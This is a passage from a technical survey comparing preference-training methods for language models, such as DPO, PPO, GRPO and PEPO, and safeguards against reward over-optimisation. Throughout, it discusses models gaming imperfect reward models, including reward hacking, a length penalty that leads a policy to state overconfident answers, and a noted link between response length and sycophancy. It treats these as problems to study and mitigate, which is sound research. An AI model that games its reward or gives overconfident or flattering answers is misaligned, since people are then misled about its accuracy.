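| DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| DPO, Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| IPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| IPO, Arena-Hard | 17.8 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| KTO, AlpacaEval 2 | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
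| KTO, Arena-Hard | 12.5 | 14.9 | 14.3 |

DPO and IPO gained the most, while several of KTO's differences are within the margin of error. The fixed-reference scores come from an earlier paper whose set-up the team reproduced, so small differences in training could account for part of the gains. When the team started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3, DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 was only about three points.

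In theory, a moving reference only weakens the penalty. If each round is fully optimised and followed by a hard update, $k$ rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by $k$, as with repeated rounds of SteerLM 2.0 that start from the latest policy. In the opening example, two rounds at β = 1 would raise the second answer to 0.45, the same as one round at β = 0.5.

In experiments with the Pythia model, the trust-region versions had higher GPT-4 scores than the ordinary methods at the same large KL divergence, and lowering β did not let the ordinary methods match them. This suggests that quality depends on more than distance from the reference model, whereas Gao and colleagues found that for PPO it depended only on distance. The trust-region and ordinary methods have the same optima, so the likely cause is the path that training takes.

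The updates also need tuning, and a good value of α transfers between settings no better than a good value of β. On Reddit summaries with the Pythia model, soft updates with α = 0.6 won slightly more often than they lost against DPO, but with α = 0.8, the value used for the Llama 3 results above, they lost 75% of comparisons.

### Merging two restraints into one

He et al. argue that PPO's KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, $\pi_0$, increasingly conflicts with PPO's clipping, which keeps the policy close to its own recent version, $\pi_t$. The further $\pi_t$ moves from $\pi_0$, the fewer policies are close to both, and these may not include the best ones.

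They propose a single penalty with two parts:

$$\beta\,\big[\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\big]$$

Here α divides the weight between the two models. Combining the logarithms shows that this equals, up to a constant, an ordinary KL penalty with a blended reference model:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \propto \pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$$

As the policy improves, so does the blend, and high-reward answers that $\pi_0$ rarely wrote become cheaper to reach. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the second answer in the opening example rises from 0.10 to 0.23 after one exact round, 0.33 after two and 0.39 after three. It never passes 0.45, because the policy stops changing when

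$$\pi \propto \pi_0\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r}{\alpha\beta}\Big)$$

This is the usual solution with αβ in place of β, so the blend keeps a fixed limit on drift as long as α is above zero, unlike repeated hard updates.

He and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct judging answers to 1,000 prompts:

| Method | Reward | Wins against the starting model | Wins against PPO |
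|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | – |
| Two-part penalty, no clipping | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Two-part penalty with clipping | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

The two-part versions also gained more reward at a given KL divergence. That alone would be weak evidence, because in Gao and colleagues' sweep an ordinary penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without improving the gold reward. The judge's verdicts are stronger evidence, although they come from a single model on one task.

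The team's full method, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), replaces PPO with weighted fine-tuning. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training raises the log-probability of each in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}\exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The first factor reduces the weight of answers that have become more common than at the start. The second increases the weight of answers with a high advantage, $A$. Every weight is positive, so DAR never directly lowers an answer's probability. He and colleagues report that DAR outperforms both RLHF and online preference methods.

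### When the true utility is the wrong reward

Changing the reward can also offset the reference model's influence. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that under a KL penalty, even a perfect measure of what the user wants can be the wrong reward to optimise.

In one example, a base model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. The left-leaning answer has a utility of 1 for the user, and the neutral answer has a utility of 2. Optimising these utilities with β = 1 makes the neutral answer 23% likely, for an average utility of 1.23. Optimising exaggerated rewards of 0 and 3 with the same β raises the neutral answer's probability to 69% and the average utility to 1.69.

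Exaggerating rewards without limit would remove the penalty's protection, so Wang and colleagues restrict rewards to a range from 0 to $B$, which keeps the KL divergence below a limit proportional to $B/\beta$. They prove that the best reward in this range is $B$ for answers whose true utility is above a threshold and 0 for those below it. The threshold differs between prompts and equals the resulting policy's average utility. A developer can estimate it by sampling answers from the base model.

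In the two-answer example, exaggerating the reward is the same as lowering β to a third. The egg question, with its three answers and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, allows a fairer comparison:

| Reward optimised | β | Average utility | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 1 | 1.35 | 0.32 nats |
| 2 for the best answer, 0 for the others | 1 | 1.43 | 0.47 nats |
| True utility | 0.8 | 1.49 | 0.48 nats |

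At the same β, training on the two-level reward gives the user more utility than training on the true utility, but it moves the model further from the reference model. At nearly the same distance, training on the true utility with a smaller β gives the user more. This is because both use the same objective, and its solution has the highest average reward possible at its distance from the reference model. The true utility is therefore the wrong reward to train on only if something other than distance determines β.

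A two-level reward also helps when the reward model is imperfect, because an answer that the model greatly overrates earns no more than one just above the threshold. Wang and colleagues tested the approach by steering frozen models as they generated text, without training a policy. GPT-4 judged the resulting answers at least as good as each baseline's in more than 66% of comparisons on average. That figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would score above 50% against each other.

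## Guarding against errors the penalty misses

A KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model, but it does not depend on how much evidence supports each reward. Other safeguards either make training more conservative about answers that few people have judged or correct the reward itself.

### Pessimism about rarely judged answers

Suppose raters compare each of two answers with the same standard answer. Answer A wins 490 of 1,000 comparisons, and answer B wins one of two. B's estimated win rate is slightly higher, at 50% against 49%, so a policy that maximises the estimate chooses B, even though two comparisons provide almost no information about it.

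Pessimism lowers each estimate according to how uncertain it is. One simple rule adds two imaginary losses to every answer's record. A's estimate drops only from 49.0% to 48.9%, but B's falls to 25%, which puts A ahead.

This caution matters because optimisation favours answers whose estimates are too high. If 100 answers with a true win rate of 50% are each compared twice, about 25 will win both comparisons and have an observed win rate of 100%. Each of these would rank above an answer that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons. Adding the two imaginary losses to every answer's record lowers their win rate to 50%, while the well-tested answer stays at about 60% and ranks above them.

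### Coverage of one policy or of all

Single-policy coverage means the judged answers represent what one good policy would write, while all-policy coverage means they represent what every possible policy might write, including policies that favour strange answers.

Suppose a good policy always gives an answer that makes up 20% of the judged data. Its coverage ratio is 1/0.2, or 5. If another answer makes up only 0.1% of the data, the ratio for all policies is at least 1,000. If the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to this ratio, a guarantee that depends on all-policy coverage needs at least 200 times as much data as one that depends only on the good policy's coverage.

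If a method has a guarantee that needs only single-policy coverage, then with enough data the trained policy will be nearly as good as any policy the data cover well. An overrated answer that hardly anyone judged therefore can't make the policy much worse than a well-covered alternative, as it can in over-optimisation. This is why Barla and colleagues treat such a guarantee, which DPO lacks, as the theoretical certificate of robustness. Even with the guarantee, the policy may not find excellent answers that are missing from the data.

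### A steeper penalty on rare answers

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, obtain a single-policy guarantee with a one-line change to DPO. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, adds a second measure of drift to the KL divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - 1\right)^2$$

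Squaring the ratio heavily penalises large increases in a rare answer's probability. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, as the rare reward grows from 100 to 10,000, the KL penalty falls from 0.082 to 0.002 nats, while the chi-squared penalty rises from about 50 to 5,000.

If $z$ is the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of an answer, DPO's implicit reward is $\beta\log z$. The new method replaces it with $\beta(z + \log z)$. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, the learned reward overrates one of them by 1, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy then depends on how common the overrated answer was:

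| Overrated answer's reference probability | Optimum with KL alone | Optimum with both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% | 72% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 0.9% |

With both penalties, the overrated answer becomes at most about nine times as likely. The penalties would equally hold back a rare answer that really is better.

Chi-squared preference optimisation needs no extra model or data, but its guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the judged answers. Otherwise, a low reference probability may not mean that raters saw few answers of that kind. Barla and colleagues show the risk in a small simulation with three possible answers. The best answer made up 93% of the judged data, but the reference model gave it a probability of 0.025%. The method treated its high reward as unreliable and chose a worse answer. When the reference model matched the data, the method outperformed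 DPO.

### A supervised loss on chosen answers

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives a different form of pessimism by imagining an adversary that picks the reward model. The adversary tries to make the policy look bad compared with a baseline policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$, but also has to explain the recorded preferences. The training problem is

$$\max_\pi \min_r \; \eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)$$

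Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)$ is the reward model's loss on the preference data, and η sets the weight of the policy's score in the adversary's objective. Where the data are plentiful, changing the reward raises this loss, which limits how far the adversary can change it. Where there are few data, the adversary can lower the reward while barely raising the loss.

No adversary has to be trained in practice. If the order of the maximum and minimum can be swapped, the closed-form solution turns the problem into minimising DPO's loss plus one term:

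$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

When the chosen answers are the baseline, the extra term is an ordinary supervised loss. It adds negligible computation because DPO already calculates the log-probabilities of those answers.

The earlier egg example, where raters never judged the third answer, shows this effect. DPO's loss was the same for policy A, which gave the chosen answer 58.9% of the time, and policy B, which gave it 0.6% of the time. The supervised loss is 0.53 for A and 5.1 for B. The supervised term also counters likelihood displacement, as SLIME's anchor does.

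The guarantee requires a known baseline policy that the data cover well. It also requires the set of possible reward models to be convex, which isn't generally true for neural networks.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from disagreement. Developers train several reward models on the same preferences and combine their scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. For example, with three reward models:

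| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Unusual | 3.0, 1.5, −0.6 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The mean favours the unusual answer, while both cautious rules favour the ordinary one.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested these rules with a gold model, as Gao and colleagues did. The main proxies had only 44 million parameters, but the findings also held for larger ones. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty.

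Ensembles of reward models catch only errors on which their members disagree. If raters generally favour long answers, every member can learn the same bias. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, but several kinds persisted because all the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Few developers can afford several pretraining runs, so combining reward models built on different open base models may be a practical substitute, but the paper did not test this.

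A full ensemble of three reward models keeps all three in memory and runs each one on every answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the memory and computation needed by giving one network three small output layers. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this version reached a gold reward similar to a full ensemble's and needed one epoch of training instead of three. But the outputs share nearly all their parameters, so they are likely to share more errors than separate models would.

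### Keeping answers that several policies support

PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation), from Barla and colleagues, applies the same idea without a reward model. It splits the preference pairs into $L$ separate subsets and trains a policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. The modification reduces the margin that each pair demands. Apart from a correction for each policy's offset, the combined probability of an answer is proportional to the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it:

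$$\pi_{\mathrm{out}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell}\,\pi_\ell(y\mid x)$$

With two policies and the three egg answers, the calculation might look like this:

| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Lower probability | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Until it is done" | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| "Eight minutes" | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| "Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

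Policy 2 strongly favours the worst answer, perhaps because its subset contained some misleading labels, but policy 1 prevents the combined policy from making the same error.

Each policy consists of an adapter on a shared frozen model. The adapter has only 0.5–1.5% as many parameters as the model, so memory use stays modest. Training four adapters in parallel cut the time per epoch on an 8-billion-parameter model from 3.61 to 0.90 hours, though it used four GPUs instead of one.

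Generating text takes more computation because every adapter has to process each token. An exact method samples an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on the other policies' agreement. For the egg answers, it would accept 55% of samples. On real text, the acceptance rate fell towards zero as training continued, and a test on 805 prompts took about 80 hours on one GPU. Applying the minimum at each token instead took about 1.25 hours and is even more pessimistic.

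PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights for further training, so it suits only the last stage of a recipe. It's hard to use in a recipe like Olmo 3's, which follows DPO with reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

Barla and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct compare their answers with the starting model's. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. PEPO's rose and then levelled off when the ensemble was large enough, with three members for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more members to those smaller models made the results worse because each adapter saw less data. At each method's best epoch, the win rates were:

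| Starting model | PEPO | Chi-squared preference optimisation | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, but they don't include variation between training runs because each result comes from one run. The team also reports only one setting for each rival method. UltraFeedback's answers came from many models, so the rivals' theoretical assumptions did not hold. The results are promising evidence for PEPO on this kind of data, but they don't show that it outperforms the rivals when the reference model wrote the answers.

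The three guarantees have different limits:

| Method | What the guarantee assumes about the data | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared preference optimisation | The reference model wrote the judged answers | General policy classes |
| DPO with supervised loss | The data cover a known baseline policy well | Convex classes |
| PEPO | No knowledge of how the answers were produced | Tabular settings only |

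In a tabular setting, the learner treats every prompt and answer as a separate entry and learns nothing about one from another. PEPO's error bound grows with the number of prompts and possible answers, so it is useless as a numerical guarantee for real text. The theory also requires far larger ensembles than the experiments used. For 1,000 prompts with three possible answers each and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 43 members. No method yet provides a guarantee for general policies without requiring knowledge of the data's source, and Barla and colleagues consider finding one the most important open problem.

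### Planning for regret instead of the worst reward

Too much pessimism can also lower quality. Distributionally robust optimisation considers all reward functions within some distance of the learned one and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too conservative. They instead minimise worst-case regret, where regret is how much more reward the best policy could have earned under the same reward function.

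In the version they use for training, an adversary can change the rewards of a prompt's answers by a total of δ. If $r_i$ is the learned reward of answer $i$ and $\pi_i$ its probability, the worst-case regret is

$$\delta + \max_i\,(r_i - \delta\pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i r_i$$

For the egg answers, with learned rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the two approaches choose these probabilities:

| Answer | Worst-case reward, δ = 2 | Regret, δ = 2 | Worst-case reward, δ = 4 | Regret, δ = 4 |
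|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Until it is done" | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| "Eight minutes" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

At δ = 4, optimising the worst-case reward ignores the learned ranking, whereas minimising regret still uses the ranking and spreads probability more evenly only as the possible error grows.

The training algorithm adds a bonus to GRPO's rewards, mainly for answers that the policy rarely gives but the reward model scores highly. This discourages the policy from relying on one favourite answer. The allowance for error, δ, rises with the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, because the reward model is likely to be less reliable further from that reference. The method has no separate KL penalty and needs no additional reward models.

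In the team's experiments, their method reached the highest gold reward, at 1.43, compared with peaks of 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. The worst-case method reached 0.79, which supports their argument that too much caution can be worse than none. The exact solution assumes that the policy can choose its probabilities separately for each prompt and that every possible answer is known. In real training, the bonus has to be estimated from one group of samples, so the theory helps explain the method's design but doesn't guarantee the outcome.

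### Bounding the reward

A simpler repair is to limit how much any answer can earn. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares each answer's score with the scores of $M$ reference answers to the same prompt:

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}^m\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the new reward is the average probability that the policy's answer beats a reference answer, so it cannot exceed 1. The developer has to generate and score the reference answers, but can do so in advance.

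Suppose four answers in a GRPO group score 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the reference answer scores 1. The score of 10 may well be an error:

| Original score | Original advantage | Bounded reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | 0.50 | −1.49 |
| 2 | −0.57 | 0.73 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.28 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

GRPO makes the third answer less likely with the original scores, because the outlier raises the average, but more likely with bounded rewards. The outlier still has the highest advantage, since bounding reduces the size of an error without changing the ranking. If the reward model consistently prefers a bad kind of answer, the policy can still learn to produce it.

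### Dropping criteria from a rubric

Yang and colleagues found that rubric-based training over-optimised in their baseline runs, so they designed rubric dropout, which removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. A formatting trick that satisfies "well organised" then adds nothing to the reward when that criterion is removed. The same criteria remain for every answer in a GRPO group, so the scores stay comparable. Dropout requires no extra judge calls because the judge already grades every criterion in one call.

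The table gives the change in average gold score over steps 400–600, in percentage points:

| Model | Medical, 30% dropped | Medical, 50% dropped | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | +1.0 | +2.0 | +6.4 | +7.0 |
| 4 billion | +0.7 | +3.0 | +5.3 | +2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | +1.7 | 0.0 | +2.4 | +3.4 |

Dropping 60% of the criteria on the medical task lowered the largest model's score slightly, perhaps because too few criteria remained to define a good answer. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group also did worse than making no change.

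Dropout mainly slows the decline in scores after the peak. With half the criteria dropped, the largest model's best score rose from 31.2% to 31.5% on medicine and from 67.5% to 69.8% on science. A developer who already saves the best checkpoint would therefore gain less from dropout than the table shows.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. In the team's main comparison, it raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. This evidence is weak because nearly every result comes from one run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, whose two runs with ordinary dropout averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, while its two with block dropout averaged 25.1% and 25.9%. The reported gain of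 2.8 points compares the later run of each kind, and comparing the earlier runs would give a loss of 1.1 points.

### When a length correction moves the problem

Length correction adjusts the reward so that answers don't score higher just for being longer. A developer can subtract a fixed amount for each token, or estimate how reward typically varies with length and remove that trend. Neither method takes much extra work, but correcting one bias can strengthen another.

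Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrate this with GRPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts for 600 steps, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork's newer series. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times. The main results were:

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
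|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

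Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models favour answers that sound confident, so the policy can recover some of its lost reward by removing expressions of doubt. This explanation fits the results, but the rise in confidence is small compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may also leave the model less room to recall facts or reason before answering.

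Response length is also linked to sycophancy. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, and the responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in sycophancy in their GRPO runs.

They also retested a published correction that removes the average relationship between length and reward. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval. Those figures pooled answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-n selection compares answers to a single prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this new bias was stronger than the original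 one. Length-controlled win rates fell in two cases and rose in two.

The team proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can tell whether a correction has succeeded, moved the bias or made answers worse, even if the test includes the true reward. The outcome depends on which answers the policy can reach, so the same corrected reward can succeed with one reference model and fail with another. The team surveyed 30 earlier studies of bias correction, and none reported enough evidence to distinguish these outcomes. They recommend testing a correction with best-of-n or a short training run on at least two reference models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

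### Fresh labels for the current policy

Pessimistic methods avoid uncertain answers, but new labels can show which of those answers are good. A developer can pause training, sample answers from the current policy, have people or a stronger judge compare them, and retrain the reward model before continuing. Christiano and colleagues also collected new comparisons while their simulated robots trained. In direct alignment, the equivalent is training on newly judged pairs from the current policy. Barla and colleagues note that regenerating answers during training can also provide a single-policy guarantee, but takes more compute than ordinary DPO.

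As with human spot checks, the most useful answers to label are those with very high rewards and those on which reward models disagree. Some random samples can also catch errors that every reward model shares. At the 10 to 70 cents per label that Skywork's developers paid, a round of 2,000 comparisons would cost $200 to $1,400, plus the computation for retraining.

New labels don't remove the raters' own biases. If raters still prefer confident or flattering answers, each round can make the model give more of them. The retrained reward model can also have new errors, and a bias that changes in one round may go unnoticed until the next.

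## Choosing an objective for the data at hand

Papers that introduce a new preference-training method usually report results that favour it. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) points out that each paper uses its own base models, data and tests, which makes comparison across papers unreliable. Experiments that hold the data or the reward model fixed are a better guide, though hardly any also hold everything else fixed.

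### HelpSteer2's comparison of DPO, PPO and SteerLM

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B in several ways. Every method relied on the same raters' scores, either directly or through the same reward model:

| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
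| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

Several of these differences may be noise. The 95% intervals on Arena-Hard are about ±2.3 points and all overlap. On AlpacaEval 2, where the standard errors are about 1.4 points, no method clearly improved on fine-tuning alone. The MT-Bench scores have no intervals, and the team also used that test to pick from about 16 checkpoints in both the DPO and PPO runs. PPO's fall on TruthfulQA stands out more, because it ended four points below the fine-tuned model and seven below DPO.

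The methods also used different training data. DPO made seven passes over 7,221 HelpSteer2 pairs. PPO used HelpSteer2's prompts, but for only 64 batches of 128 answers, or about 8,000 answers. SteerLM 2.0's two rounds used 400,000 sampled answers to prompts from another dataset, Daring Anteater. SteerLM 2.0's lead over PPO on MT-Bench could come from the method, the prompts or having about fifty times as many answers.

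The most closely matched methods are iterative DPO and the first round of SteerLM 2.0. Both used 20,000 Daring Anteater prompts with ten answers each, scored by the same reward model. SteerLM 2.0 scored higher on MT-Bench (8.24 against 8.09), while iterative DPO scored higher on TruthfulQA. The match is not exact because iterative DPO kept only the best and worst answers and started from a model that had already had one round of DPO.

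The shortage of multiple-choice prompts in HelpSteer2 can't fully explain why PPO lowered the TruthfulQA score, because DPO used prompts from the same dataset and raised it.

Tuning effort differed as well. The team searched four learning rates and two KL penalties for DPO, and five of each for PPO. It reports a single learning rate for SteerLM 2.0. A wider search can find better settings, but it also tends to inflate the best score by chance. If every setting were equally good, the best of 25 noisy scores would on average be about 2 standard deviations too high, and the best of eight about 1.4.

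The fine-tuning data mattered far more than the choice between these preference methods. Fine-tuning on Open Assistant instead of Daring Anteater lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.96 to 6.75, a drop five times as large as the gap between the best and worst methods.

### PPO against DPO in 2024

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods more directly, though on a model that is now old, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2. It used five preference datasets. DPO trained on the preference pairs, while PPO used a reward model fitted to the same pairs and took its prompts from the same dataset. PPO's average across 11 tests was 0.7 points higher. It did better on coding, safety and reasoning, by 1.3 to 2.9 points, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. On the best dataset, UltraFeedback, PPO was ahead on truthfulness too, so PPO's weakness in HelpSteer2 is not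 a fixed property of the method.

The choice of dataset had a much larger effect than switching from DPO to PPO, which raised the average score by 0.7 points. DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Relabelling alone also made a difference. When the same UltraFeedback answers were labelled using an average of scores for separate qualities instead of one overall score, the average rose by 0.7 points.

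Unlabelled prompts can give PPO a further advantage. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, the policy's accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 46% to 62%. Policies trained with weaker reward models gained less from prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, and one did worse with them.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) report a larger advantage for PPO. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties. The gap narrowed when PPO was compared with iterative DPO, with 36% for PPO and 28% for iterative DPO.

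PPO needed careful tuning, however. On the introductory problems in APPS, a set of programming problems, the researchers rewarded a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model for passing test cases:

| Training | Problems solved within five attempts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO, initial settings | 18.0% |
| PPO with normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| The same with a larger batch | 42.3% |
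| The same with a slowly updated reference model | 44.4% |

PPO did far worse than iterative DPO with the initial settings and far better with the final ones. The reward was nearly perfect in both cases, so errors in a reward model can't explain the change.

DPO was just as sensitive to its data. Xu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons that cover safety and helpfulness. When the model had previously been fine-tuned only on general instructions, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time. With the same DPO loss, fine-tuning first on safe answers from SafeRLHF raised this to 71.8%, and two rounds of DPO on the model's own new answers, labelled by a reward model, raised it to 99.7%. That was about as safe as PPO, but PPO's answers were still much more helpful.

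### Comparisons since 2025

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, gave 17 algorithms the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma starting model, the same reward model and the same tuning budget. For each algorithm they tried three values of three settings. A 7-billion-parameter model then compared the best version's answers with the starting model's. These are some of the win rates:

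| Method | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO with fresh answers | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline, a simpler relative of PPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

Each test used only 200 prompts, so the margin of error is six or seven points, and the researchers estimate that the judge was correct about 70% of the time. GRPO's lead over online DPO could easily be luck, though its lead over KTO and PPO on summaries is harder to dismiss as luck.

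PPO ranked low, reversing the 2024 results, but an equal budget may not have been enough for it. The search covered PPO's learning rate, KL weight and sampling temperature but not its batch size, which had made a large difference on APPS. The DPO result is also weak evidence about training on stored pairs, because this version of DPO collected new preferences as it trained.

Li's 2026 study compares methods in one shared codebase, using Qwen 2.5 models and school maths problems from GSM8K. The figures are the percentage of problems solved:

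| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | Not run |

SimPO moved from last place to first as the model grew. Li trained only a small adapter at 7 billion parameters, but using an adapter made little difference in a check at 3 billion.

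The ranking at 7 billion parameters largely reflects how answers were formatted. The main score counts an answer only if it appears in the expected form. With looser answer extraction, SimPO scored about 81% and supervised fine-tuning about 80%, so nearly all of the nine-point gap disappeared.

SimPO's poor result in the smaller model may be due more to its settings than to its loss. Li used β = 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5. Because SimPO averages over tokens, the chosen answer's average log-probability would have to exceed the rejected answer's by 5 to reach that margin, ten times the gap in the earlier SimPO example. A β of 0.1 is much more reasonable for DPO, which sums the log-probabilities over the whole answer.

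The comparison with supervised fine-tuning also changes both the data and the method. Supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's correct solutions, while the preference methods used pairs that the models generated themselves. Supervised fine-tuning may have led in the smaller model only because it had better answers to learn from.

Li also ran 20 DPO variants five times each on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and found none significantly better than DPO. This is evidence against expecting a large gain from a new loss, but it does not show that the losses are equivalent. DPO's score varied by about 2.3 points between runs, so a variant with a similar spread would have needed a lead of about six points to pass Li's strict threshold. ORPO led by 4.1 points and did not pass. A software fault also gave 12 of the variants identical final losses in all five runs, so those runs may not have been fully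 independent.

The choice of method hardly affected scores on tests unrelated to the training data. The 1.5-billion-parameter models' average scores on three general reasoning tests differed by less than half a point.

### Separating the loss from everything else

Two methods with different names may have the same loss. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) lists two online methods, APO and XPO, as algebraically equivalent to DPO. KTO, GRPO and PPO do not reduce to DPO.

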